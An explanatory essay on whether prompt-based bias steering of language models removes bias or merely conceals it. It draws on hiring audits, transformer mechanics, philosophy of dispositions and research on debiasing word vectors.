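# Does output-level bias steering remove bias or only conceal it?

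## How output-level bias steering works

Output-level bias steering means making a language model's answers fairer by changing the text the model receives. A company that screens job applications with a model can add a sentence forbidding discrimination, tell the model to act as an impartial recruiter, show it examples of fair decisions, or paste in its equal-opportunity policy. Steering does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. The method costs almost nothing, and anyone who can write to the model can use it.

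Hiring is the standard example. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same CV twice, once with the name Tamika Williams and female pronouns and once with the name Todd Baker and male pronouns. The CV described an IT specialist with an engineering degree and a long career in military and government work. The prompt described a competitive job at Meta and told the model not to discriminate. The model recommended an interview for Williams and rejected Baker. It did not mention race or gender in its written reasoning, where it treated Williams's government experience as transferable but counted much the same experience against Baker.

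One such pair is not enough to measure the instruction's effect. A tester needs four runs: each name with the instruction and each name without it. If the outputs for the two names differ less with the instruction, the steering has reduced expressed bias, which is a systematic difference between groups in the model's outputs. Karvonen and Marks included some anti-bias instruction in every condition of their experiments, so the runs without one have to come from elsewhere. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models with a prompt that only assigns the role of hiring manager and asks for a yes or no.

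### From text to a decision

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the arithmetic for the transformer design that today's leading models share. The list of numbers that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state. Writing $x^l$ for the hidden states at layer $l$, and leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer makes two additions:

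$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer (for example, that a first name is common among Black women) can remain available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

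Attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward step works on each token separately. For each token, attention computes a weight on that token and every earlier one, then adds in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A token "attends to" the tokens it draws on. A mask blocks attention to later tokens, so information moves only forwards through the text.

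At the last position, the model turns the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores 1.5. Between those two, "Yes" has a probability of about 62%, and a model set to choose the most probable token answers "Yes". If changing the name on the CV lowers the score for "Yes" to 1.6, its probability drops to about 52%, but the answer is still "Yes". Someone who sees only the decisions can't tell that the name affected the scores.

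### Where the steering text enters

Karvonen and Marks publish their prompt template, which shows the entry points. It begins with a role ("You are a candidate screening agent"), followed by an anti-bias statement, a job description with text about the company, and the CV. Some versions then add a note that only the top tenth of applicants should pass. The prompt ends with a request for the answer.

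The anti-bias statement is an instruction, the simplest kind of steering. The two researchers tried four. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, borrowed from earlier work at Anthropic, warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups. The third was an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a statement of fairness principles several paragraphs long.

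The opening role is a simple persona. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) separates prompts that assign the model an identity ("You are a concerned mother") from prompts that describe its audience ("The user is a concerned mother"). Either kind can appear in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that take precedence over a user's messages. The model's developer may write a base for this prompt, and the company building a product on the model may add its own text. The company often cannot see the developer's part, and the user typically sees neither.

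Worked examples are sample inputs paired with the desired answers. A recruiter might put three CVs, each with a sound decision, before the real CV. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes how models pick up a task from such examples without updating their parameters, and notes that the results are sensitive to the wording and even the order of the examples.

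Retrieved documents also end up in the prompt. In many products, a search component picks passages that seem relevant from a collection of files and pastes them into the prompt. Karvonen and Marks pasted in text by hand from the careers pages of Meta, General Motors and Palantir. Their template puts this text between the instruction and the CV. A deployer may add a document to steer the model towards fairness, but a document that someone added for another reason can also shift the answers.

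To the model all of this is extra tokens. The later tokens attend to them, and by that route alone the steering text affects the answer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, put the effect in a form that can be measured. Take a response that a model wrote with the steering text in its prompt, and run the same response through the model again without that text. For the $i$-th token of the response,

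$$A_i^{\text{steered}} = A_i + \Delta_i$$

where $A_i$ is the hidden state without the steering text and $\Delta_i$ is whatever the text contributed. When they steered a small Llama model towards sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), $\Delta_i$ was large at some tokens and close to nothing at others. That experiment did not concern fairness, but the equation holds for any prompt.

An instruction therefore changes hidden states for as long as it stays in the prompt, but its position determines which ones it can change. In the template above, the anti-bias statement precedes the CV, so it can affect the hidden states of every CV token. If the same statement comes after the CV, the mask prevents this. The hidden states of the candidate's name are then the same as they would be with no instruction, and they keep any information they hold about the candidate's race. The instruction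 can then affect only the tokens that follow it, by changing what information the model carries to them from the CV and how it uses that information.

### Fine-tuning and activation steering

Much of the evidence about hidden bias comes from two other common ways to change how a model answers. The first, fine-tuning, continues the model's training on new examples, such as fair answers to loaded questions, and adjusts the weights until the outputs shift. The change applies to every later input, whether or not the prompt mentions fairness. Ostermann and colleagues observe that fine-tuning is hard to reverse, whereas a deployer can undo an instruction by deleting it.

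Activation steering leaves both the weights and the prompt alone and edits the hidden states while the model runs. In the most common version, the software adds a fixed vector to them:

$$A_i^{\text{steered}} = A_i + \alpha z$$

Here $z$ is a direction associated with some trait and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often find $z$ by taking the average hidden state over texts that show the trait and subtracting the average over texts that do not. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model do not normally have.

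Karvonen and Marks distinguish prompting from internal editing by their aims. Prompting means telling the model not to use demographic information, while internal editing is meant to remove the model's ability to represent or process that information. Their own edit is related to the additive version. They find the direction along which hidden states differ between, for example, Black and White candidates, and move every hidden state to the midpoint along that direction.

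Papers define "steering" differently. Heyman and Vandeputte use it for both "prompt steering" and "activation steering". Ostermann and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use it only for interventions on the model's internals, so a claim that "steering reduces bias" may have nothing to do with prompts. "Output-level steering" covers only what is given to the model as input: instructions, personas, examples and documents. It is named for the output because that is what the method aims to change.

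### How testers measure expressed bias

The usual test is the paired-prompt audit. A tester gives the model two inputs that differ only in a cue to a protected attribute (one that should not affect the decision, such as race or gender) and compares the outputs. The design comes from labour economics. Gao and colleagues follow a well-known experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

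The cue is usually a name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another study of résumé screening, uses its race and gender labels as shorthand for what a name suggests, not as facts about a person. Pronouns can also be the cue. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its decision on a university application with top grades and a middling test score when only the pronouns changed.

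Pairs like that one, in which the two versions get different decisions, are called discordant, and they carry all the information about the gap. Gao and colleagues define the gap as the approval rate for White-coded names minus the rate for Black-coded names, in percentage points. They put 24,024 pairs to each model, with the models set to choose the most probable token so that chance in the sampling would not create differences. The oldest of the fourteen, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes to only the White-coded name in 953 pairs and to only the Black-coded name in 443. In all the other pairs both candidates got the same answer. The gap is therefore

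$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \times 100 \approx 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

Could that be luck? If the name made no difference on balance, the discordant pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953 - 443| - 1)^2}{953 + 443} \approx 186$$

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap is reversed in several of the newer models in the study.

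A model can react to names and still have a gap near zero, because the gap is a net figure. The gap is zero for a model that never reacts to names, but also for one that favours White-coded names in 500 pairs and Black-coded names in another 500. The number of discordant pairs distinguishes the two models, so any audit should report it alongside the gap.

Researchers also use ready-made benchmarks, and three of them recur in the literature on steering:

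- BBQ, by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias. A 78-year-old and a 22-year-old run a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. With no further information the right answer is "unknown", while other versions add a fact that settles the matter, to see whether the stereotype overrides it.
- StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, compares how probable a model finds a stereotyped completion ("Girls tend to be more soft than boys") and an opposed one ("determined"). The ideal score is 50, meaning that the model prefers the stereotype half the time.
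- WinoBias, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tests whether a system links "he" or "she" to the right person in a sentence about, say, a physician and a secretary. A biased system is more accurate when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job.

These tests are old for the field but still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on BBQ, and *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) uses BBQ and StereoSet to judge whether anti-bias prompts work. Their coverage is narrow in places. WinoBias includes only English, two genders and 40 occupations, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). StereoSet is not meant to locate bias within a model, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). Zhao and colleagues warn in a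 footnote that failing their test shows that a system is biased, but passing it may not show that the system is free of bias. This warning applies well beyond their own test.

### What a passed test leaves open

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model that decided on mortgage applications approved 27.27% of those with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Only 22 of 1,500 pairs received different decisions within the pair, and they split 12 to 10. This is about as clean as a paired-prompt audit can get. Race may have no bearing on the model's decisions, or the model may still hold associations that would produce a gap if something in the present set-up didn't keep them out of the answer. The approval rates are compatible with both explanations. The same doubt arises when an instruction has closed a gap, because the steering may have removed the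 bias or only concealed it.

Evidence from inside a model also cannot settle by itself whether steering removes bias or only conceals it. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, to read a candidate's race or gender from hidden states, but Parrish and colleagues caution that bias in a model's representations does not by itself mean its outputs will be biased.

If a company's deployed model is no longer biased, a good test result should still hold after a new job description, different retrieved documents or an update to the developer's part of the system prompt, which the company may never see. If the bias is only suppressed, any of these changes could bring it back, and the company would be relying on an audit of a prompt it no longer uses. Bias in hiring software also carries legal risk. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In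 June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large American employers use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

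## What it would mean to remove or conceal a bias

A bias is a departure from some standard. In hiring and lending, the usual standard is that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute should get the same decision. But people who call a system biased often don't say which standard they mean. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about writing on machine learning. They argue that a law or a protected attribute can supply the standard for a system that makes decisions, but that nothing supplies one for a language model in general use.

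A difference between groups is a bias only where the standard for the task requires equal outputs. A translator who puts "the doctor has arrived" into Spanish needs to know the doctor's gender, because Spanish has "la doctora" for a woman and "el doctor" for a man. Correct translations therefore differ systematically by gender.

### Expressed, encoded and used

Even under a fixed standard, researchers use "bias" to mean several things. Expressed bias appears in a model's outputs. Encoded bias is a stereotyped association, such as nurse with female, that a researcher can read from the model's hidden states. An encoded attribute is information about a particular person's group that a researcher can read from those states, whether or not a stereotype goes with it. Encoded information counts as used information if altering it changes the output.

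Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured expressed and encoded bias with the same prompts. A typical prompt was "My friend is a nurse", which gives no clue to the friend's gender. They had the model continue such prompts 60 times for each profession and counted the continuations about a woman ($n_F$), about a man ($n_M$) and about someone of unstated gender ($n_N$). The expressed bias for a profession is

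$$\text{bias} = \frac{n_F - n_M}{n_F + n_M + n_N}$$

which runs from −1 (always a man) to 1 (always a woman). For encoded bias they took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and measured how far it lay along a direction that separates words like "woman" and "she" from "man" and "he". The friend has no gender in these prompts, so any lean towards female has to come from the word "nurse". A probe that reads "female" from Tamika Williams's CV shows something else. It has found an encoded attribute, which is simply a fact about the applicant, and it gives no information about stereotypes.

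The distinction between encoded and used information is older than language models. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) traces it through philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and separates four properties of an internal state: it may carry information, the information may be useful for the task, it may be in a format that the rest of the system can work with, and the system may actually use it. In one example, a rat searches a maze for food. Its brain may register the texture of the walls in detail, which doesn't help it find food but would help if it looked for a place to climb out. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar pair of tests from the philosopher Harding, under which a network represents a feature only if its activations carry information about the feature and the network uses that information for the task in question.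 A network may therefore use information in one task that it does not use in another.

A person can have some of these properties without the others. A judge who knows a defendant's race and gives it no weight encodes the attribute but does not use it. A translator can use such an attribute without stereotype or bias. A clerk who thinks one group makes unreliable tenants might follow his office's fairness rule only when reminded of it. His encoded bias is the same every day, but he expresses it only on days without a reminder.

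Expressed bias can also occur without a stored stereotype. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes three evaluators who reject the same woman, Mary, from graduate programmes in mathematics. The first has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. The second sincerely believes in equality but unconsciously associates women with being bad at maths. The third is a computer program that compares applicants with past students who did well. Most of those students were men, so Mary resembles them less, and the program can reject her without containing anything that amounts to a belief about women.

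However, expressed bias leaves some trace inside a language model. The model computes its output from the final hidden state, so if the outputs differ between groups, the hidden states must differ too. A simple probe can still miss this difference. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the eye contain the identity of what a person is looking at, but in a form that a simple linear read-out cannot recover.

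Real judges seem to be closer to the clerk than to the ideal judge. Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*, gave American trial judges the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort faces and words. Most White Americans are faster when White faces share a key with good words than when Black faces do. The judges had the same kinds of associations as other people. These could influence their judgment, but judges with enough motivation could compensate. In an interview about the study for ABA Journal's *Asked and Answered*, one of the researchers says that the judges treated defendants the same when the case description stated race explicitly, but that the associations influenced their decisions when it did not and they were off their guard.

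### A toy model with three repairs

A small invented example shows how different repairs can produce the same audit result. Suppose a screening model gives each applicant the score

$$s = q + 0.4g$$

where $q$ is merit and $g$ is +1 for members of group A and −1 for members of group B. It recommends an interview when the score is at least 1. Two applicants with a merit of 1.1 then score 1.5 and 0.7, a gap of 0.8, and only the one from group A gets an interview.

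There are three ways an engineer might repair this:

- Erasure deletes $g$ from the model, so that $s = q$.
- An instruction leaves $g$ in the model but sets its weight to zero for as long as the model heeds the instruction.
- A correction leaves both $g$ and its weight in place, and subtracts $0.4g$ whenever the applicant's name reveals the group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* describes a human counterpart to this correction: the philosophers Kelly and Roedder's "savvy grader", who adjusts her marks to offset the biases she probably has.

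In a paired-prompt audit that varies only the name, both applicants score 1.1 and get interviews under all three repairs. More pairs would not help distinguish the repairs, because the gap is exactly zero in every pair.

Suppose next that the model only half follows the instruction, so the weight on $g$ falls to 0.2 instead of zero. The two applicants score 1.3 and 0.9, and the one from group B loses the interview again. If the model follows the instruction to a degree $h$ between 0 and 1, the gap between their scores is $0.8(1-h)$. When $h = 0.5$, the decision depends on group for anyone whose merit is at least 0.8 but below 1.2. Applicants outside this range get the same decision whichever group they belong to, so an audit that used only very strong and very weak CVs would miss the bias.

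"Half heeded" could also mean that the model follows the instruction fully in half of its runs and not at all in the other half. The average gap is still 0.4, but different people are rejected. If the weight is always 0.2, a group B applicant with a merit of 1.3 scores 1.1 and is accepted. In the runs where the model doesn't follow the instruction, the same applicant scores 0.9 and is rejected.

Instructions to avoid bias can fail in practice. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested models on Japanese-format CVs and found that an explicit fairness instruction did not overcome the bias that came from inferring gender from applicants' names. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several anti-bias prompting strategies and found none that worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

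The correction has a different weakness because it only operates when a CV includes a name. Suppose the employer removes the names, but each CV still lists a college that draws most of its students from one group. The model infers $g$ from the college, the correction never operates, and the scores go back to 1.5 and 0.7. An instruction that the model fully follows still works, because it sets the weight on $g$ to zero however the model inferred $g$. Erasure also works, provided it removes $g$ itself and not just the names on the CVs.

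The gaps in score between the two equally qualified applicants are:

| Condition | No repair | Erasure | Instruction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the CV, instruction fully heeded | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name on the CV, instruction half heeded | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| College in place of the name, instruction fully heeded | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Karvonen and Marks tried the college version on real models. They added a line to anonymised CVs about membership of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory), and this line was enough to bias the models' decisions. A college also indicates prestige and region, as they acknowledge. Their best evidence that race was involved is that the gap between the two groups of CVs shrank when they neutralised race directions in the hidden states. They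 had found these directions using a separate set of synthetic texts.

A probe inside the toy model would find $g$ after both the instruction and the correction, but not after erasure, so it could not distinguish the first two. To do that, a researcher would have to change $g$ inside the model and leave the name alone. Flipping $g$ from +1 to −1 for the group A applicant would leave the score at 1.1 if the model fully follows the instruction. Under the correction, the score would fall to 0.3, because the model now subtracts 0.4 for the inferred group and another 0.4 for the name. The correction therefore uses group information twice, and the audit gap is zero only because the two uses cancel.

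Two uses cancel only if they match in size. If the correction subtracted $0.6g$, the group A applicant would score 0.9 and the group B applicant 1.3, reversing the bias. Rachlinski and colleagues describe a study of physicians in which something like this happened. Doctors with stronger pro-White associations were more likely to offer the appropriate treatment to a White patient than to a Black patient with the same condition. But among the 67 doctors who had some idea of what the study was about, those with stronger pro-White associations were more likely to recommend the treatment for the Black patient.

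### The argument for concealment

The case that steering conceals bias has four premises:

1. After steering, a researcher can still recover the stereotyped association from the model.
2. An association that a researcher can recover can affect the model's outputs.
3. It will affect them under inputs that occur in ordinary use.
4. A system that is disposed to treat groups differently under such inputs is biased.

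If all four hold, the model is still biased, and an audit that found no gap did so because the steering had concealed the bias, whether or not anyone intended to hide it.

Bouchouchi and colleagues give the best evidence for the first premise, that the association is still there, though they tested fine-tuning and not prompts. They fine-tuned three small open models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. In Llama, the expressed bias for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. The gender lean in the hidden states also shrank, but it stayed above the level they got from 200 random directions. On this evidence, fine-tuning removed only some of the encoded bias.

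Recovering an applicant's group from a model's internal states after steering may not mean much, because the applicant's name is still in the prompt and a flexible enough probe will find the group. Baker and colleagues note that on the loosest definition, any internal state that varies with the input represents the input. The premise, however, is about an association, such as a lean towards female for "nurse", rather than an encoded attribute. To test it, a researcher would use prompts that do not indicate gender, a simple read-out and a baseline for chance, and would compare the same model with and without the anti-bias instruction. If the lean fell to chance under the instruction, the premise would fail, at least for that kind of read-out. The fine-tuning results cannot replace this comparison, because an instruction does not change the weights.

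**Can it affect outputs?** A model may hold information that has no effect on its outputs. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that Mistral-7B's internal arrangement of demographic groups resembles the pattern in their real survey answers, yet swapping the entire identity in the prompt changed its predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Researchers can test for an effect by altering the information inside the model and checking whether the output changes. When Bouchouchi and colleagues deleted the gender direction from their fine-tuned model, under a prompt that had brought the stereotypes back, the spread of gender scores across professions fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Because the premise is only that the association can affect outputs, one positive result supports it more than one null result counts against it. A null result in survey prediction, for example, doesn't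 rule out an effect in hiring decisions.

The prompt that brought the stereotypes back told the model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time. Expressed bias returned to its old level or exceeded it. This shows that the model still knows the stereotypes, but not that they would affect an ordinary answer. A model that answers such a request with stereotypes has done what the user asked, and an unprejudiced historian could do the same.

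Bouchouchi and colleagues provide better evidence with two tests that are more realistic. In short reading texts for people learning English, fine-tuning cut expressed bias from 0.28 to 0.08. In bedtime stories about people in the same professions, it did not reduce the bias at all, although nobody had asked for a stereotype. The college line that Karvonen and Marks added to their CVs is just as ordinary. Settling the premise for a particular product would require running the steered system on a representative sample of its real inputs, with enough of the rarer kinds to detect a gap in them.

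**Is a disposition enough?** The last premise leads into an old dispute about dispositions such as fragility. A carefully packed glass will not break when someone knocks the box. Many philosophers hold that the glass is still fragile and that the packing only blocks the process by which the blow would break it. They call the packing a "masker", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). An anti-bias instruction looks much like the packing. Without it the model discriminates again, which suggests that the model was biased all along.

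The philosophers Choi and Gundersen deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without its packing, which is a different disposition. By the same reasoning, the unsteered model is disposed to discriminate but the steered model is not. One can reply with a principle David Lewis accepted, that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. On this principle, the packed glass must be fragile because an unpacked duplicate of it is.

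But the principle has apparent counterexamples. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker noted that his key would lose its disposition to open his front door if someone changed the lock, even though the key itself would be the same. Vulnerability seems to work the same way, since a town becomes less vulnerable when its neighbours sign a peace treaty. Bias could be like fragility, or it could depend partly on surroundings, as vulnerability does, and no experiment on a model will show which.

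Whether a prompt instruction removes a bias or conceals it depends largely on what counts as "the system". If the system is the model's weights, the instruction is external to it, like packing around a fragile glass. If the system is a finished product with a fixed prompt, the instruction is part of the product, and the relevant evidence is how often someone edits, shortens or drops it. Fine-tuning is less like packing because it changes the weights, so an exact duplicate of a fine-tuned model would have the repair too.

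Refuting this argument would not prove that steering had removed the bias. Mary's third evaluator could have no stored association to recover, which would make the first premise false in its case, and still reject women it should admit.

### Bias as treatment and bias as disposition

A rival view does without the hidden association. In *Implicit Bias is Behavior*, the psychologist De Houwer argues that implicit bias is something people do, not something they possess. People show it when their behaviour is automatically influenced by cues to someone's social group. On his account, a biased result on the Implicit Association Test is itself biased behaviour, produced under controlled conditions, rather than evidence of a hidden structure. It relates to biased hiring roughly as driving in a simulator relates to driving on a road, so how well one predicts the other depends on how similar the circumstances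 are.

De Houwer was writing about people, but the view applies easily to models. A paired-prompt audit observes a model's behavior under simulated conditions. On this view, bias is a matter of treatment, so a model that reliably treats groups equally has no bias left, concealed or otherwise, whatever a probe can detect inside it. If a model treats applicants equally when it sees names but unequally when it sees colleges, it is unbiased in the first set of conditions and biased in the second.

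This view has a good deal in its favour. Applicants gain or lose by decisions, not by hidden states. The view also avoids a problem that De Houwer notes with indirect measures. When one fails to predict behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the measure or the theory behind it is at fault. Indirect measures often predict behaviour only weakly. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a review in which scores on the Implicit Association Test had a correlation of 0.24 with behaviour between White and Black people, so the scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in that behaviour. Earlier work on language models also found weak links between encoded and expressed bias. Bouchouchi and colleagues suspect that the links were weak because researchers had used different prompts to measure each kind of bias. When Bouchouchi and colleagues used identical prompts for both, they found a strong link for professions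 and sports.

The behavioural view is compatible with studying a model's internals. De Houwer regards research on mental mechanisms as a complement to research on behaviour, since a theory of what causes behaviour can suggest ways to change it. A behaviourist auditor could similarly use a probe to decide which inputs to test next.

On the dispositional view, whether a system is biased depends on what it would do, including on inputs it has not yet received. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats attitudes as bundles of tendencies to speak, judge, feel and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jordan, who says that women make good philosophers but doesn't read their work. For Schwitzgebel, Jordan is somewhere between believing this and not believing it. A model that ignores names but reacts to colleges would be partly biased in much the same sense.

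Critics object that dispositions explain nothing, because the behaviour used to define a disposition is the same behaviour it is supposed to explain. This objection is weaker for models than for people. In the toy model, a researcher could find the weight of 0.4, change it and see the gap change. That would be evidence for the disposition's basis that doesn't come from the audit.

Reliably equal treatment can count as removal on both views, but "reliably" means something different on each. On the behavioural view, it means across the inputs that the system actually receives. Suppose the toy model ignores its instruction in one application out of 100. The average gap is then 0.008, which a company might fairly call negligible. Out of 50,000 applications, though, 500 would have scores that are 0.4 too high or too low. The average describes this reasonably well if those 500 are scattered at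 random, but if they all went to one employer, whose long job description causes the model to ignore the instruction, that employer's applicants face the full gap of 0.8. So a behaviourist needs to say how finely to divide the conditions of use before averaging.

On the dispositional view, removing a bias also requires equal treatment under inputs that could plausibly occur but have not, such as an unfamiliar cue or a shortened prompt. This requirement needs a limit, because almost any capable model will produce stereotypes when a user requests them. Philosophers set such limits by naming the trigger and the response, as in "disposed to break when struck". A hiring model might be described as "disposed to score equally qualified applicants differently when the CV names a college and the prompt contains the anti-bias instruction", which an auditor can test directly.

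Erasure in the toy model counts as removal on both views. On the behaviourist view, the correction also counts as removal in an office where every CV carries a name, until the first anonymised CV arrives. On the dispositional view, it never counted if anonymised CVs were a realistic prospect from the start. The instruction counts as removal on the behaviourist view as long as the model follows it in use. For it to count on the dispositional view, the model would also have to follow it under every plausible change to the input, and the prompt would have to count as part of the system.

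## Debiased representations that still encode gender

The suspicion that debiasing hides bias instead of removing it comes from research on word vectors, which programs used to represent meaning before today's language models. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word appears, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. "Nurse" has the same word vector in every sentence, whereas a language model's hidden state for it also depends on the surrounding text.

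Researchers tried to remove bias from these vectors, and later from whole neural networks, by editing the numbers or changing the training. Although this is not output-level steering, it is still a good test of the concealment claim, because researchers could check whether a bias that had disappeared by one measure still showed up by another.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word vectors, each made of 300 numbers, that the word2vec program had learned from Google News articles. Arithmetic on such vectors solves analogies. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", and between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

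Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a direction, and a word's bias is how far its vector points in that direction. Any one pair has quirks ("man" is also a verb), so Bolukbasi and colleagues used the main direction shared by ten such pairs. The positions of occupations along the he–she axis had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped those occupations are.

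Their repair applies to every word that is not gendered by definition. If $g$ is the gender direction, scaled to length one, the new vector is

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

The top line deletes the part of $w$ along $g$, and the bottom line restores the vector's length to one. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally close to both.

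Take some invented vectors with only three numbers. Let "he" be (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "she" be (−0.8, 0, 0.6), so that $g$ is (1, 0, 0). Let "nurse" be (−0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" (−0.48, 0.8, 0.36) and "captain" (0.6, 0, 0.8). The repair sets the first number of the three occupations to zero and rescales the rest, which turns "nurse" into (0, 1, 0), "receptionist" into (0, 0.91, 0.41) and "captain" into (0, 0, 1). The similarity of two words is the sum of the products of their coordinates:

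| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 0.48 | 0 |
| nurse, he | −0.48 | 0 |
| nurse, captain | −0.36 | 0 |
| nurse, receptionist | 0.93 | 0.91 |

By the definition, "nurse" no longer has any gender bias. It also still sits right next to "receptionist".

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, tried to keep the bias out during training. (Jieyu Zhao also led the work on WinoBias, the pronoun benchmark.) They modified GloVe, another program for learning word vectors, so that it would store gender in the last coordinate, which a user could then drop. The training minimises

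$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

Here $J_G$ is GloVe's ordinary loss, which fits the vectors to how often words occur together. $J_D$ pushes apart the last coordinates of words like "father" and "mother". $J_E$ penalises neutral words if their other coordinates point along the gender direction. The two $\lambda$s weight $J_D$ and $J_E$.

The average projection of occupation words on the he–she axis fell from 0.080 in ordinary GloVe to 0.052 in gender-neutral GloVe. The 2016 method, applied to ordinary GloVe, reduced it to 0.019. Both repairs also reduced bias in a program that used the vectors to work out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher on WinoBias sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that went against it. The gap was 16.1 points with gender-neutral GloVe without its last coordinate and 15.7 with the 2016 method,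 so about half of it remained after either repair.

### Why the neighbours keep the bias

Both methods define bias as projection on the gender direction and reduce it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the debiased vectors in ways that did not depend on that direction. They labelled each word male or female by its gender bias in the original vectors, then tested whether the label could still be recovered from the debiased ones.

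In the first test, they used a standard algorithm to sort the 1,000 most biased words, half male-leaning and half female-leaning, into two clusters without giving it any information about gender. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict whether the other 4,000 leaned male or female. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in either test. In the third, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original lean.

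| Test | 2016 method: before | 2016 method: after | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

They also repeated three standard association tests, one of which measures whether women's names are closer to family words and men's names to career words. All three associations were still statistically significant in both sets of repaired vectors.

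The arithmetic of similarity explains most of this. Write $w_\perp$ for the part of a vector that does not lie along $g$. The similarity of two words then splits into two terms:

$$w \cdot v = (w \cdot g)(v \cdot g) + w_\perp \cdot v_\perp$$

Projection removes the part of two words' similarity that comes from the gender direction and, apart from rescaling, leaves the rest unchanged. The part it removes is usually tiny. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute projection of 0.08 across 327 occupations, and for two words with that projection, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also move away from "she".

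Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about part of the problem and called it indirect bias. In their vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball-football axis, though "bookkeeper" still was. Their method can therefore reduce the indirect bias that lies along the gender direction, but Gonen and Goldberg argue that much of it lies elsewhere.

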